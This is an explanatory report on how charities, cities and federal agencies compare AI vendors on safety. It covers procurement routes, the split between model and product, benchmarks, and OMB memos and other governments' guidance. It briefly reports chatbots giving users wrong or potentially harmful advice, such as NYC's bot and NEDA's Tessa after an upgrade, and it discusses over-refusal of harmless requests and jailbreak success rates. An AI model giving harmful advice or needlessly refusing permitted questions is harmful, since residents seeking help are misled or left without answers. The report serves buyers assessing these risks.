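# How Nonprofits and Public Agencies Compare AI Vendors on Safety

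## What buyers are comparing when they compare AI safety

Most charities, cities and government departments get AI through procurement, the formal process of choosing and contracting for goods or services, because few of them can build their own. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees involved in AI purchases for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the seven US cities in the study had no capacity to develop AI in-house. Buyers like these are responsible for what a system does to the people they serve but seldom have anyone who can test it, so they compare vendors on safety mostly by reading about them.

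Suppose a county benefits office wants a chatbot to tell residents which benefits they may qualify for and how to apply. A small software firm sells one. The answers are written by a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. The firm rents the model from the large AI company that trained it and pays by use. The company that trains the model is called the developer, and the company that sells to the buyer is called the vendor. A vendor may also be the developer itself, or a reseller that adds nothing.

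### How AI reaches the buyer

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, splits a federal purchase into three phases. Before the award, the agency defines what it needs and prepares an invitation to bid. During the award phase, it evaluates offers, negotiates and picks a winner. After the award, it oversees the vendor's performance until the contract closes. For the benefits office, that would mean deciding how accurate the chatbot has to be, comparing the bids against that standard, and checking the chatbot's answers again whenever benefit rules change.

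The textbook way to go through these phases is a competitive tender, which is designed to compare vendors side by side. The buyer publishes a request for proposals, vendors reply in writing, and a panel scores the replies. But buyers get a good deal of their AI in other ways.

Under a framework contract, a central body negotiates prices and terms once, and many organisations order from the result. This is quick, but the buyer gets terms that somebody else wrote. Officials at the US disaster agency FEMA told GAO that they used an existing contract for an AI planning tool because a new one would have missed their deadlines. They then found they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Cities do something similar when they "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating its terms.

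Small purchases don't go through a tender. Below a set price, which varies by city, an employee can pay with a government purchasing card. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the thresholds exist to sort purchases by risk, using price as a proxy. Price is a poor proxy for the risk of AI, because a chatbot that costs a few hundred dollars a month can advise thousands of residents.

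Vendors also offer free and discounted accounts. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced that US federal, state, local and tribal governments would pay no licence fee for ChatGPT, normally $15 per user per month, and half price for usage, from October 2026 to the end of 2028. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, had arranged an earlier offer at $1 per agency in 2025. GSA says the new agreement includes its own AI terms to protect government data, and agencies can order through its standing framework contract. A caseworker who opens a free account alone gets only the company's standard terms. Free products can also bypass oversight. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how the data company Palantir gave New Orleans predictive policing software at no charge. The city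 paid nothing, so the usual checks, including city council approval, never started, and key officials did not know that the arrangement existed.

On the last route, an organization gets AI without deciding to buy it. GSA acquired software for tracking building and equipment maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that nobody had asked for. If the benefits office's case-management supplier did the same with a benefits adviser, the office would have no rival bids to compare. It might not notice the feature, but if it did, it would have to decide whether to leave it on.

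### The model, the product and the company

A buyer who asks whether an AI system is safe may be asking about the model, the product or the companies behind them. The model is what the developer trained. The product is the model plus everything the vendor puts around it, such as standing instructions, a searchable store of benefit rules, filters and the screen that residents see. The companies differ in how they handle data, report incidents and warn customers about changes. A product can be unsafe even when the evidence about its model is good.

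An experiment with food pantries shows how much the lookup system can change the same model's error rate. *TRACE* (Hasan, Cure and Sarkar, 2026) tested a chatbot built over a Kansas directory of about 800 pantries, using 1,000 artificial questions, 16 models and four versions of the lookup system that finds candidate pantries. With the weakest lookup, a plain text index, 5.71% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named at least one pantry that was not in the directory. With the strongest, which stored locations and opening hours as linked records, that fell to 0.61%. The share of answers that met every condition in the question rose from 72% to 98%.

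The smallest model in the test, with half a billion parameters, beat GPT-5.5 on both measures when the small model had the best lookup and GPT-5.5 had the worst. A food bank that chose by the model's reputation could have ended up with the worse pantry-finder. The result is limited because half the questions asked only about location, which suits a system that stores locations as records. The choice of model also still mattered. When both had the best lookup, the smallest model named unlisted pantries about nine times as often as GPT-5.5.

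GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, is a real system similar to the benefits chatbot. The Government Digital Service reported in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that the latest version runs on Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud platform. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%. The agency credits both its own data scientists and better underlying models, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

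When several parties supply parts of an AI system, each typically sees and controls only the parts it manages, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) points out. In the paper's example, an employee tells a workplace mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and the language model writes a crisis response. A formal report follows. A test of the language model alone would miss the problem, because the model only responded to the case that the other parts had assembled.

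For the benefits chatbot, the facts lie roughly like this:

| What the benefits office wants to know | Who holds the answer |
|---|---|
| What text did the model learn from, and what went wrong in the developer's own tests? | Developer |
| Which benefit rules does the chatbot search, and who last updated them? | Vendor |
| What instructions and filters surround the model? | Vendor |
| Who keeps residents' conversations, and for how long? | Vendor, developer and any cloud host, each for its own copy |
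| Which version of the model is answering today? | Vendor, if it tracks the developer's changes |
| Are the answers right for this county's residents? | The office's own caseworkers, once they check |

A vendor that stands between the AI developer and the buyer may know less than its sales staff imply. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) notes that people who sell packaged AI software do not necessarily understand how it works technically. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) argues that even a competent vendor is in a weak position because developers hold most of the know-how, testing resources and bargaining power. The information that the EU's AI Act requires developers to pass down the chain is limited, and the Act relies on written agreements between the companies to fill the gap. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation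 Models* (2025) assigns each risk-management task to the party with the information or ability to do it, and says downstream firms should ask the developer for whatever they lack. A buyer such as a benefits office can at least find out whether its vendor has asked the developer for this help.

The company matters partly because products change after the sale. The US government launched a public chatbot at America.gov on 29 September 2026. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the chatbot answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing official findings that fraud had not changed the outcome. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". It was unclear whether anyone had altered the settings, but a test on launch day would not have shown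 how the chatbot answered the next day.

### Which harms count as safety

The word "safety" covers at least seven different worries in the material buyers read, and an organisation that advises poor households should not weigh them equally.

The first safety risk to compare is factual error, because in benefits advice a wrong answer is the most likely way to hurt someone, though some people would count it as a quality problem. The standard cautionary example is New York City's chatbot for business owners, which ran on Microsoft's cloud platform. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recalls that when The Markup and the newsroom THE CITY tested the bot, it wrongly said that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers and that employers could take a cut of workers' tips. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and seemingly narrowed the questions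 the bot would take. A new mayor's administration removed it in early 2026. GOV.UK Chat was tested far more, including with the UK's AI Security Institute, but a tax expert still reported misleading answers about who qualifies for tax-free childcare, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). Such errors are hard to catch afterwards, because a resident who is wrongly told they do not qualify will probably never apply, and so never complain.

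Data security and privacy are nearly as important. People asking about benefits disclose income, illness, immigration status and violence at home, and a food bank's client list is itself sensitive. Buyers have to check what every company that handles the data does with it. OpenAI states that it does not use ChatGPT Enterprise customers' inputs or outputs to train its models, but that promise doesn't cover what a small vendor does with the logs on its own servers.

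Bias, in this setting, means that two people in the same circumstances get different answers. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) includes a test for this that covers 50 US government benefits. Each benefit has one question where the person is eligible and one where they are not, so the right answers are known in advance. If the answer to the same question changes with the way the person writes, someone is getting a wrong answer. Benefits offices have good reason to care about this, and in many places they have a legal duty to.

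Harmful content, such as abuse or encouragement of self-harm, is a smaller risk for a chatbot that discusses only benefit rules, though some of its users will be in distress. The model's developer has more control over such content than the vendor does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that blocking prohibited content inside the model is more reliable than having each downstream firm build its own safeguards.

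Resistance to manipulation is the system's ability to withstand jailbreaking, which means tricking it into breaking its rules. A successful jailbreak usually causes only embarrassment if the chatbot just repeats public guidance, but it can expose a resident's records if the chatbot can open case files.

Unauthorised actions become a concern once the system is an agent, meaning that it takes steps such as submitting a form or sending a message rather than only answering questions. Products are moving in this direction, and the Government Digital Service is already experimenting with AI that completes tasks on a user's behalf. A benefits office whose chatbot gains the power to change an address or withdraw a claim should treat unauthorised actions as one of its main concerns.

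Much of the public argument about AI is about severe misuse, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. This is a serious matter for developers and governments, but it is nearly irrelevant to a food bank choosing between two pantry-finders, because neither product is likely to give an attacker anything new. How a developer handles severe misuse may still be a sign of how carefully it works in general.

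### The words for safety evidence

A safety figure is any number published as evidence of how often an AI system does something harmful or unauthorised. Many appear in a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it made and tested a model and what the model's limits are. A system card also covers the safeguards around the model. Both describe the developer's work, so neither shows whether the small firm's benefits chatbot is safe.

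A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which testers run on several models to compare their scores. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) is unusually close to the example. It has 22,066 questions and answers drawn from the British government's website, with benefits among the topics. The scoring method breaks each answer into single claims, checks every claim against the expected answer, and lowers the score for omissions. Eleven models, now dated, averaged between 0.75 and 0.87 out of 1 when they had no sample answers to copy. A model wrote the expected answers, and people checked only a sample of 100. The tested models also lacked the searchable store of rules that a vendor would normally add, so the scores are weak evidence about any finished product.

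Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It usually produces an attack success rate, which is how often attacks work, either per attempt or within a stated number of attempts. The second rate can be much higher. If 1% of single attempts succeed and attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries succeeds about 10% of the time.

GOV.UK Chat blocked all 508 jailbreak attempts made during its pilots. With that many attempts, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as about 0.6%, and it could be higher against attackers more skilled than those in the pilots.

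Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. It can make a system look safer while making it less useful, since a chatbot that declines everything never gives illegal advice or gets tricked. Majithia and colleagues found that every model declined fewer than 2% of the questions, and they worry that this is too few, given how often the answers contained mistakes. GOV.UK Chat, which is instructed to stay within official guidance, answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Some of the other 12% were probably too vague to answer well. But a person asking whether they can claim can't tell a needless refusal from a cautious one, and a buyer who sees only the attack success rate won't learn how often either happens.

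## How agencies and nonprofits choose AI vendors now

To choose between two chatbots based on how often they give wrong answers or refuse reasonable questions, a buyer needs someone who will ask the vendors for the figures, can understand them and has the authority to act on them. Research on how cities, federal agencies and charities choose AI suggests that at least one of these requirements is often unmet. Most of this research is based on interviews, so it is better at showing how purchases go wrong than how often.

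The most detailed study is still the one by Johnson and colleagues. They interviewed 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024, and compared their accounts with the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. They recruited interviewees through their own professional contacts, which skewed the sample towards large cities, and they didn't interview any vendors. The cities were only starting to write their AI rules then, so some of what the employees described has probably changed.

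### Who reviews a purchase

Many people review the bids in a formal tender. A procurement specialist showed the researchers a past IT purchase in which ten employees scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to pick three for a live demonstration. The criteria the specialist named, such as the project plan and the qualifications of the vendor's team, would suit any software project. The same scorecard could cover safety, but only if someone added a question about it.

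Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities without a tender. Nineteen interviews can't establish how much of it does, but they show how little some cities know about their own AI. One IT director said it was hard even to find out about cheaper tools until someone had already bought them. One employee believed their city had never bought any AI, while colleagues said it had. Other cities were stricter, and one centrally reviewed anything that involved an outside company, even a donation.

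Three of the seven cities had added a separate AI review, in which IT staff assess a tool's risks before anyone acquires it. This can catch free tools that the procurement department never sees, but it does little good if the reviewers can't reject a tool. One IT director turned a product down after the vendor said basic information about its performance was "proprietary". The director could do so because a city policy made the review compulsory. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A city that can manage only one reform would probably gain more from letting reviewers reject tools than from writing a longer questionnaire.

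Aid organisations seem to have even less formal review. Coppi (2026), in *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, reports that none of the organisations consulted had an official procurement procedure specific to AI. Many staff instead search the product description for words that suggest AI, then decide how closely to review the product based on who requested it. A request from the team that protects people at risk gets more scrutiny than one from an administrative office. This is a sensible way to ration time, but an administrative office can easily buy a note-taking tool that processes the same people's details. The keyword search also depends on how vendors describe their products. Interviewees said they encountered products wrongly labelled as AI more often than products with hidden AI, so staff spend some of their time checking products that don't use it.

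Coppi wrote the report for Access Now, a digital rights group, with funding from the German Foreign Office. It draws on desk research, two workshops and 70 interviews with people including aid workers, academics and company staff. Because Coppi rarely says how many people held a view, and Access Now campaigns on the subject, the report is better evidence of what can happen than of what is typical.

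Its most useful contribution is a list of the ways that AI gets into an organisation, with the procedure that normally applies to each. In simplified form:

| How the AI arrives | Example | Usual procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation buys or licenses it | A subscription to an AI system | Procurement |
| The organisation builds it, alone or with a partner | A custom chatbot | Part procurement, part project management |
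| Staff start using it | A chatbot app on a work or personal device | None, except perhaps access controls on work devices |
| A supplier adds it | New features in a software update | A notice of new terms, or a prompt to install |

Staff use of AI tools is very common. Coppi cites a survey of 2,500 aid workers by Data Friendly Space, which builds data tools for the sector. It found that 93% of respondents had tried AI tools, but only 8% of organisations had integrated them. Among nonprofits more generally, survey results published by Candid, a nonprofit information service, show that only half of respondents had paid or enterprise versions of AI tools and nearly a quarter used free ones. When staff open their own accounts, whoever signs up first chooses the vendor.

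Updates from suppliers are harder to control because they can change a product after the organisation has carefully checked it. The US National Eating Disorders Association offered a chatbot called Tessa that gave pre-written answers. Its vendor, Cass, added generative AI in a system upgrade, and Tessa began giving users potentially harmful advice. The association took it down. Cass said the contract allowed the upgrade, while the association's leaders said nobody had told them about it and they would not have approved it.

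An AI product can go unnoticed just as easily in a large contract. Ireland's Department of Justice got Microsoft's Copilot chatbot as part of a tender for a cloud-based customer service system, so the department never held a separate competition for the chatbot. The minister said that staff had tested it internally first. According to Coppi, when outside experts repeated the test, most of the answers were wrong or misleading.

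Bridgespan's *Choosing Your AI Path*, by Wong, Brine and colleagues (2026), draws on a survey of 917 nonprofit leaders and staff that the consultancy ran with NTEN, a nonprofit technology network. Only 38% of organisations had written guidance on safe and responsible AI use, and 57% had not named a group to oversee AI. Organisations without such a group may still check vendors, for example through an IT manager, so the 57% figure doesn't measure how many buy without checking.

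The sample is also self-selected. NTEN and Bridgespan's *2026 State of Nonprofit AI Adoption and Governance* (2026) used an open survey link, and the invitation asked board members, consultants and service providers to forward it to people inside nonprofits. People interested in AI are more likely to answer such a survey, so the sector as a whole may be less organised than these figures suggest. Respondents could skip questions, and only 340 answered the one about whether their organisation had a formal AI roadmap.

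### What reviewers can judge

City IT departments know how to check software for security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Johnson and colleagues found that these checks often make up the whole review. They work for a payroll program, which either calculates the right tax or has a bug that someone can fix. But a chatbot can pass them all and still give residents wrong answers every day. One city team that had recently bought a chatbot service had not considered the risk that it would make things up, and inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

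The questions a city asks vendors depend a lot on who already works there. Cities with privacy programmes tended to give AI work to their privacy staff, who asked vendors where training data came from and whether people had consented. Most employees interviewed did not mention privacy when describing their review criteria. In cities without privacy or surveillance policies, employees were much more positive about AI for policing.

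Asking vendors for numbers doesn't help much if agency staff can't interpret them. A privacy manager in a large city said that her department asks vendors for measures such as R-squared, which describes how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but then asked, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" The reform efforts that supply cities with questions deliberately let each city set its own acceptable level, because cities differ in how much risk they will accept. That is reasonable in principle, but it leaves the hardest judgement to staff who, like this manager, don't know how to make it.

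Vendors also test on their own private datasets. Suppose one bidder for the county's benefits chatbot reports 95% accuracy and another reports 88%. The first may have tested with simple questions about office hours, and the second with questions about how a part-time job affects a disability payment. The office can't tell from those figures which chatbot is better, and the vendor that tested more honestly may lose the contract. Several employees said they would rather have someone else vet AI systems, for instance through a certification scheme.

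Federal agencies have far more staff than cities but describe similar trouble. For its 2026 report, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA, including 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. It also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. GAO picked the acquisitions for variety, so the results don't generalise to the whole government. It chose two of the departments partly because their AI buying was relatively mature, so less experienced agencies may well find buying AI harder.

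Officials at all five agencies named the same six problem areas: getting access to technical experts, protecting government data and intellectual property, slow acquisition procedures, defining requirements and contract terms, testing early and continuously, and working out what AI will cost. Access to experts and testing bear most directly on comparing vendors for safety.

Veterans Affairs ran into the shortage of experts in a purchase similar to the county's chatbot. When it was buying AI to help assess veterans' benefits claims, officials struggled to write effective evaluation factors, the criteria an agency uses to compare bids, and blamed limited technical expertise. If a federal department with its own benefits administration has trouble writing these criteria, a county office is unlikely to manage it without help.

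Officials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are too varied and complex. Some agencies with money test products themselves. Managers of Maven, a military system that analyses images to find potential targets, gave small contracts to several vendors and tried their products before committing to larger contracts. GSA tests the models it offers to other agencies, partly to see whether new versions justify much higher prices. A food bank can't pay three vendors to compete for its business, but it could ask each for a free trial.

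Nonprofit leaders are worried about the right AI risks. *AI with Purpose* (Smith Arrillaga, Grundhoefer and Im, 2025) reports on a survey of 451 nonprofits and 215 foundations, conducted in April and May 2025 for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research organisation. Among nonprofit leaders, 73% were concerned about misinformation or inaccurate results, 67% about data security and privacy, and 50% about bias. About half of the nonprofits the center approached responded, which makes the sample stronger than one from a survey open to anyone with the link.

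The same leaders had few people who could check whether those worries were justified. In 17% of nonprofits, no staff member had a solid understanding of AI, and in another 45% only a few did. Most nonprofits (83%) said that none of their foundation funders had talked to them about AI. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues describe a nonprofit called BASTA, which built an AI tool to help first-generation college students find careers. Some of the foundations it approached doubted that they could vet the technology or answer their own boards' questions about it.

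### How vendors answer questions

Some vendors are frank about their products' limits. One told a city in which conditions its autonomous drones were less accurate, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of those conditions. But Johnson and colleagues heard many more stories about vendors that would not provide basic information, change their contract terms or add safeguards that cities wanted. Vendors often said that answering a tender's AI questions, or filling in the FactSheet that some cities use, would reveal intellectual property.

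Vendors withheld much more than trade secrets. Employees said some vendors would not give separate accuracy figures for different demographic groups, which a city needs to see whether a system works worse for some residents. Others would not say whether they would use the city's data to train their models, although a short answer to that question seems unlikely to help a competitor.

Nobody counted how many vendors answered and how many refused. Employees may remember difficult vendors better, and the vendors had no chance to give their side. A refusal is still some information, and the buyer can get it just by asking. A vendor that answers has at least shown that it can find the person who knows.

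According to several accounts in the study, vendors did not report even basic information unless the city asked. Sales representatives strongly influenced what employees thought AI could do, and their demonstrations resembled pitches. A benefits office that doesn't know to ask about an AI tool's wrong answers will therefore probably hear only about the time it will save.

Vendors can continue to refuse requests once the contract is in force. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still working well. The vendor supplied neither an evaluation nor advice on how to do one, so staff invented their own measures. Four of the 19 interviewees said their cities evaluated AI themselves, while seven thought monitoring and audits should be the vendor's job.

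Aid organisations often rely on trust instead of questioning vendors. Experts who had supported technology partnerships told Coppi that due diligence could feel like box-ticking, with each side trusting the other to have done the real assessment. A partnership can then go ahead without anyone confirming that an assessment exists. Organisations also screen vendors by whether they have signed a recognised ethics charter, belong to a trusted platform or have worked with the organisation for a long time. A long relationship is decent evidence that a vendor will respond when something breaks, but much weaker evidence about a chatbot the vendor added last month.

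### What decides a purchase

Price is the factor with the strongest evidence behind it. Johnson and colleagues describe cost as a central factor in cities' decisions, and four of their interviewees recalled turning down AI because it was too expensive. GAO reports that the Army rejected a proposal to license AI for its combat vehicles at around $300,000 per vehicle a year, or more than $500 million a year in total. Veterans Affairs dropped a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Coppi likewise describes aid procurement as price-based and says it favours financial, performance and liability considerations over human rights.

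In the NTEN and Bridgespan survey, Wong and colleagues report that only 27% of organisations named cost as a major barrier to adopting AI, fewer than named staff time (34%) or a lack of clear policies, governance or strategy (29%). But that question is about whether to use AI at all, so a charity that finds AI affordable in general may still take the cheaper of two products.

Existing suppliers have an advantage that scorecards don't record, because their AI often arrives inside software that the organisation can't do without. Six of the 19 city employees described trouble disabling AI features in systems their cities already relied on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but a video-call service is much easier to replace than a city's main office software. Nonprofits also get AI this way. Community Rebuilders, a housing charity in Michigan,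 gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to its staff of about 60 through TechSoup, which supplies technology to nonprofits. Wong and colleagues present this as a success, reporting that it saves more than 15 hours a week in fundraising season, but they don't mention whether the charity considered any other product.

Advice from peers probably matters, though nobody has shown how much. City employees learned about AI from networks such as the GovAI Coalition, from academics and from paid consultants such as the research firm Gartner. Employees in smaller cities were less likely to know about such networks. These accounts don't show whether the advice changed which vendor was chosen.

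Safety and privacy concerns sometimes stop a purchase, as they did for the IT director who refused to accept "proprietary" as an answer. Some aid organisations also screen out companies controlled by defence interests. In these cases the buyer rejects a vendor for its conduct, but neither Johnson and colleagues nor GAO describes a buyer using published safety figures to choose the safer of two acceptable vendors.

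*Choosing Your AI Path* gives no results on how nonprofits vet vendors, and the main findings of *AI with Purpose* are about use, concerns and funding. Neither survey ranks safety against other reasons for choosing a vendor, such as price, an existing supplier relationship or a colleague's recommendation. A survey could measure this fairly cheaply by asking about the last AI product each organisation acquired: how many vendors it considered, what staff read about them, and why it rejected the others. Asking about general concerns isn't enough, because a leader who worries about accuracy may still choose the tool that came with the office software.

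### Press coverage and published safety figures

There is very little direct evidence that buyers use news reports or published safety figures to choose between vendors. The city employees talked about demonstrations, peers and consultants, and the study does not report them using press coverage. Press coverage may still have influenced them in ways the interviews missed, because the interviewers asked people to walk through the steps of a purchase, from planning to contract. A panel member who had read about New York City's chatbot might give a similar product a lower score without recording the reason.

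One case from the aid sector suggests that press coverage may have little effect on which vendors organisations choose. In 2025 journalists reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft then cut off some of the services involved. Many aid organisations depend on Microsoft, and their principles require them to stay neutral in a war, but Coppi found that the sector had mostly kept silent. Coppi also found it unclear whether such conduct would affect future contracts. Organisations can reconsider a supplier in private, but if coverage this serious produced no visible change, a story about a chatbot's poor test results is unlikely to sway a buyer with no alternative supplier.

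Coppi lists reliance on existing comparative evaluations of AI models, along with outside audits and certificates, among the measures that organisations use to reduce risk when they buy or license a system. Coppi doesn't say how many organisations rely on such evaluations, or show that a score ever decided a purchase. Johnson and colleagues, writing about cities, point to a lack of standard benchmarks for public-sector uses, which would limit what a buyer could do with published scores.

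### What buyers pass on to the next buyer

A record of how a product behaved in real use, written by someone with no stake in selling it, would help the next buyer more than most published scores. GAO found that Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and their policies did not require them to. Officials at all four agencies said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own.

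When Veterans Affairs retired a system that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts, the officials in charge did not write down what they had learned, although the department had several other AI purchases under way for suicide prevention. At FEMA, staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected mistakes in regions that looked different from the training images. They told the vendor but kept no record, so colleagues elsewhere in the country who used the same contract could not look up the problem. FEMA then extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months.

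The White House budget office had already told agencies in April 2025 to share what they learn about buying AI, including useful contract language, through an online repository run by GSA. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require staff to collect lessons for the repository, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

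## Setting safety requirements: what procurement guidance tells buyers to ask

An office with no AI expert and no record of how other buyers fared can still use a published list of questions. Governments, standards bodies and charities have produced many of these lists, and some specify which documents to request. Almost none set a standard for judging vendors' answers. A benefits office that follows one of these lists will have more information about each vendor, but it will still have to decide how many wrong answers from an AI system it can accept.

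### Federal rules on how carefully to buy

The US federal government has some of the most detailed rules, in three memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Federal agencies must follow them, but counties and charities can choose whether to adopt them.

The memo numbered M-25-21, from April 2025, governs how agencies use AI, whether they buy it or build it. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. For these uses OMB requires seven practices:

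- test the system before launch
- write an impact assessment, which someone outside the project reviews
- monitor the system afterwards
- train the staff who operate it
- keep a suitable degree of human oversight
- give people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

An agency that can't comply has to stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing. Small, short pilots are exempt if the same officer approves them, so a trial chatbot could reach the public before anyone has completed these steps. Under the testing rule, an agency without access to the model can put questions to the service and check the answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results.

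OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it affects people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits, but again only where the output is a principal basis for what the agency does. A federal version of the benefits chatbot would be borderline, because if it wrongly told someone that they didn't qualify and they never applied, the agency would arguably have made no decision. Officials could defend either classification, and their choice determines whether the seven practices are mandatory.

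Agencies use this discretion. Hiring is also on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency considers AI that helps evaluate applicants unlikely to be high-impact. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, notes that leaving so much to each agency makes consistent implementation harder.

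OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) governs purchases. It covers tenders issued since the end of September 2025 and older contracts that agencies have extended since then. The agency assembles a team from several departments, lists the likely risks and makes an early judgement on whether the use will be high-impact. It tells bidders the result where practicable. It then has to test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable", and the contract has to let it keep testing with data the vendor can't see.

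That is a lot of work, but much of it requires knowing the service more than knowing AI. OMB also encourages agencies to describe the outcomes they want and how to measure them, instead of specifying the technology. A benefits office can do this fairly well because its caseworkers know what a good answer looks like.

The memo has a large exemption for common commercial products with AI embedded in them. Under OMB's test, a product must be widely available to the public and have substantial uses other than AI. A word processor that corrects grammar would probably be exempt, while one that people use mainly for its AI would not. The memo's requirements therefore don't cover some of the AI that is added to existing software without review.

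### The documents that M-26-04 requires

OMB's M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is the most specific of the memos about paperwork. It implements the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and its purpose is narrower than safety. Agencies must determine whether a large language model complies with two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means, roughly, that developers don't deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

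The main worry about a benefits chatbot is that it will give wrong advice, which the truth-seeking principle partly covers. Neither principle covers leaked personal data, jailbreaks or unauthorised actions.

Since 11 December 2025, every federal tender for a language model has had to request at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer states what customers may and may not do with the model
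- a model card, a system card or a similar document about the data
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be an ordinary inbox

A non-expert could collect all four documents quickly, since large developers already publish ones like these. But they would barely help a buyer tell two bidders apart. If two small firms build benefits chatbots on the same model, both can submit the developer's use policy and model card. The minimum set need not cover what differs between the products, such as the store of benefit rules and the filters.

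The optional requests are more useful. An agency can add them if its planned use calls for more assurance, and OMB suggests that this may be so for systems that face the public. They fall into four groups:

| Subject | What the agency can ask for |
|---|---|
| Training and configuration | Steps taken to keep answers factual; standing instructions for questions where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory; what the filters block; red-teaming for bias; any training outside the US; changes made to satisfy other governments' rules |
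| Evaluations | Results and methods of bias tests; benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on clear and ambiguous questions, sometimes in several languages |
| Controls for the customer | Ways to add instructions or filters; tools for comparing models; features that make the model cite its sources |
| Changes by the vendor | Filters, instructions or extra training that the vendor has added to another company's model |

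For the benefits office, the last group matters most, because it describes what the small firm itself did. The scores on ambiguous questions would also help, since residents rarely describe their circumstances completely.

OMB acknowledges that a reseller can supply only what the developer will share, and tells agencies to take this into account. This is fair to resellers, but it means that two bids for the same model can include very different documentation for reasons unrelated to safety.

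Footnote 12 contains the most important rule for comparing vendors. Agencies collect the disclosures to check compliance with the principles, and they can use them more broadly to evaluate offers only if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. Suppose one bidder sends a thorough bias evaluation and another sends a model card that just meets the minimum. If the agency didn't list the quality of this evidence among its criteria, it can't prefer the first bidder on that basis.

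The memo directs agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if the winning vendor refuses to correct a violation. It also covers language models inside other software, which M-25-22 may exempt. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The Pentagon issued templates for applying the memo on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that they include a form for choosing which disclosures to require, and wording for both the solicitation and the contract. A smaller buyer could reuse that structure and replace the two principles with its own concerns. The phrase itself may not last across government, since the GSA contract clause that took effect on 19 October mostly drops it (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

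### Guidance from other governments and standards bodies

Britain relies mainly on advice. *PPN 017* (2025), a procurement policy note for central government departments and their agencies, includes questions buyers can put to suppliers about whether they used AI to write the bid or will use it to deliver the service. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins explains that the questions are optional and that buyers don't score the answers. An official who used them would learn whether a bid involved AI, but little about how well the AI worked.

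The British *Guidelines for AI procurement*, from June 2020, address the benefits office's problem more directly. They tell buyers to make decisions in a team with varied expertise and to assess their data before they start. They predate today's chatbots, so a buyer would have to add its own questions about invented answers and changing models. The Crown Commercial Service, which runs framework contracts for the public sector, lists the guidelines among its key publications for AI buyers. *Departments get new procurement guidance prioritising national security* (Dunton, 2026) describes a June 2026 policy that instead treats AI as a matter of secure supply chains.

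The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026), last revised in July, is a guide that a non-expert could use immediately. For each topic, it lists questions to ask, what to look for in the answers and what to write down. On limitations, for example, it suggests asking how the supplier helps users avoid relying on the system too much, and how someone affected by an outcome can complain. The buyer should look for documented failure points and a practical explanation, and should not accept "trust us". The buyer then records what documentation the supplier provides and how often it changes.

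This has no legal force and sets no pass mark. But a buyer that fills in the same headings for every vendor can compare the answers side by side, which the British questions don't allow.

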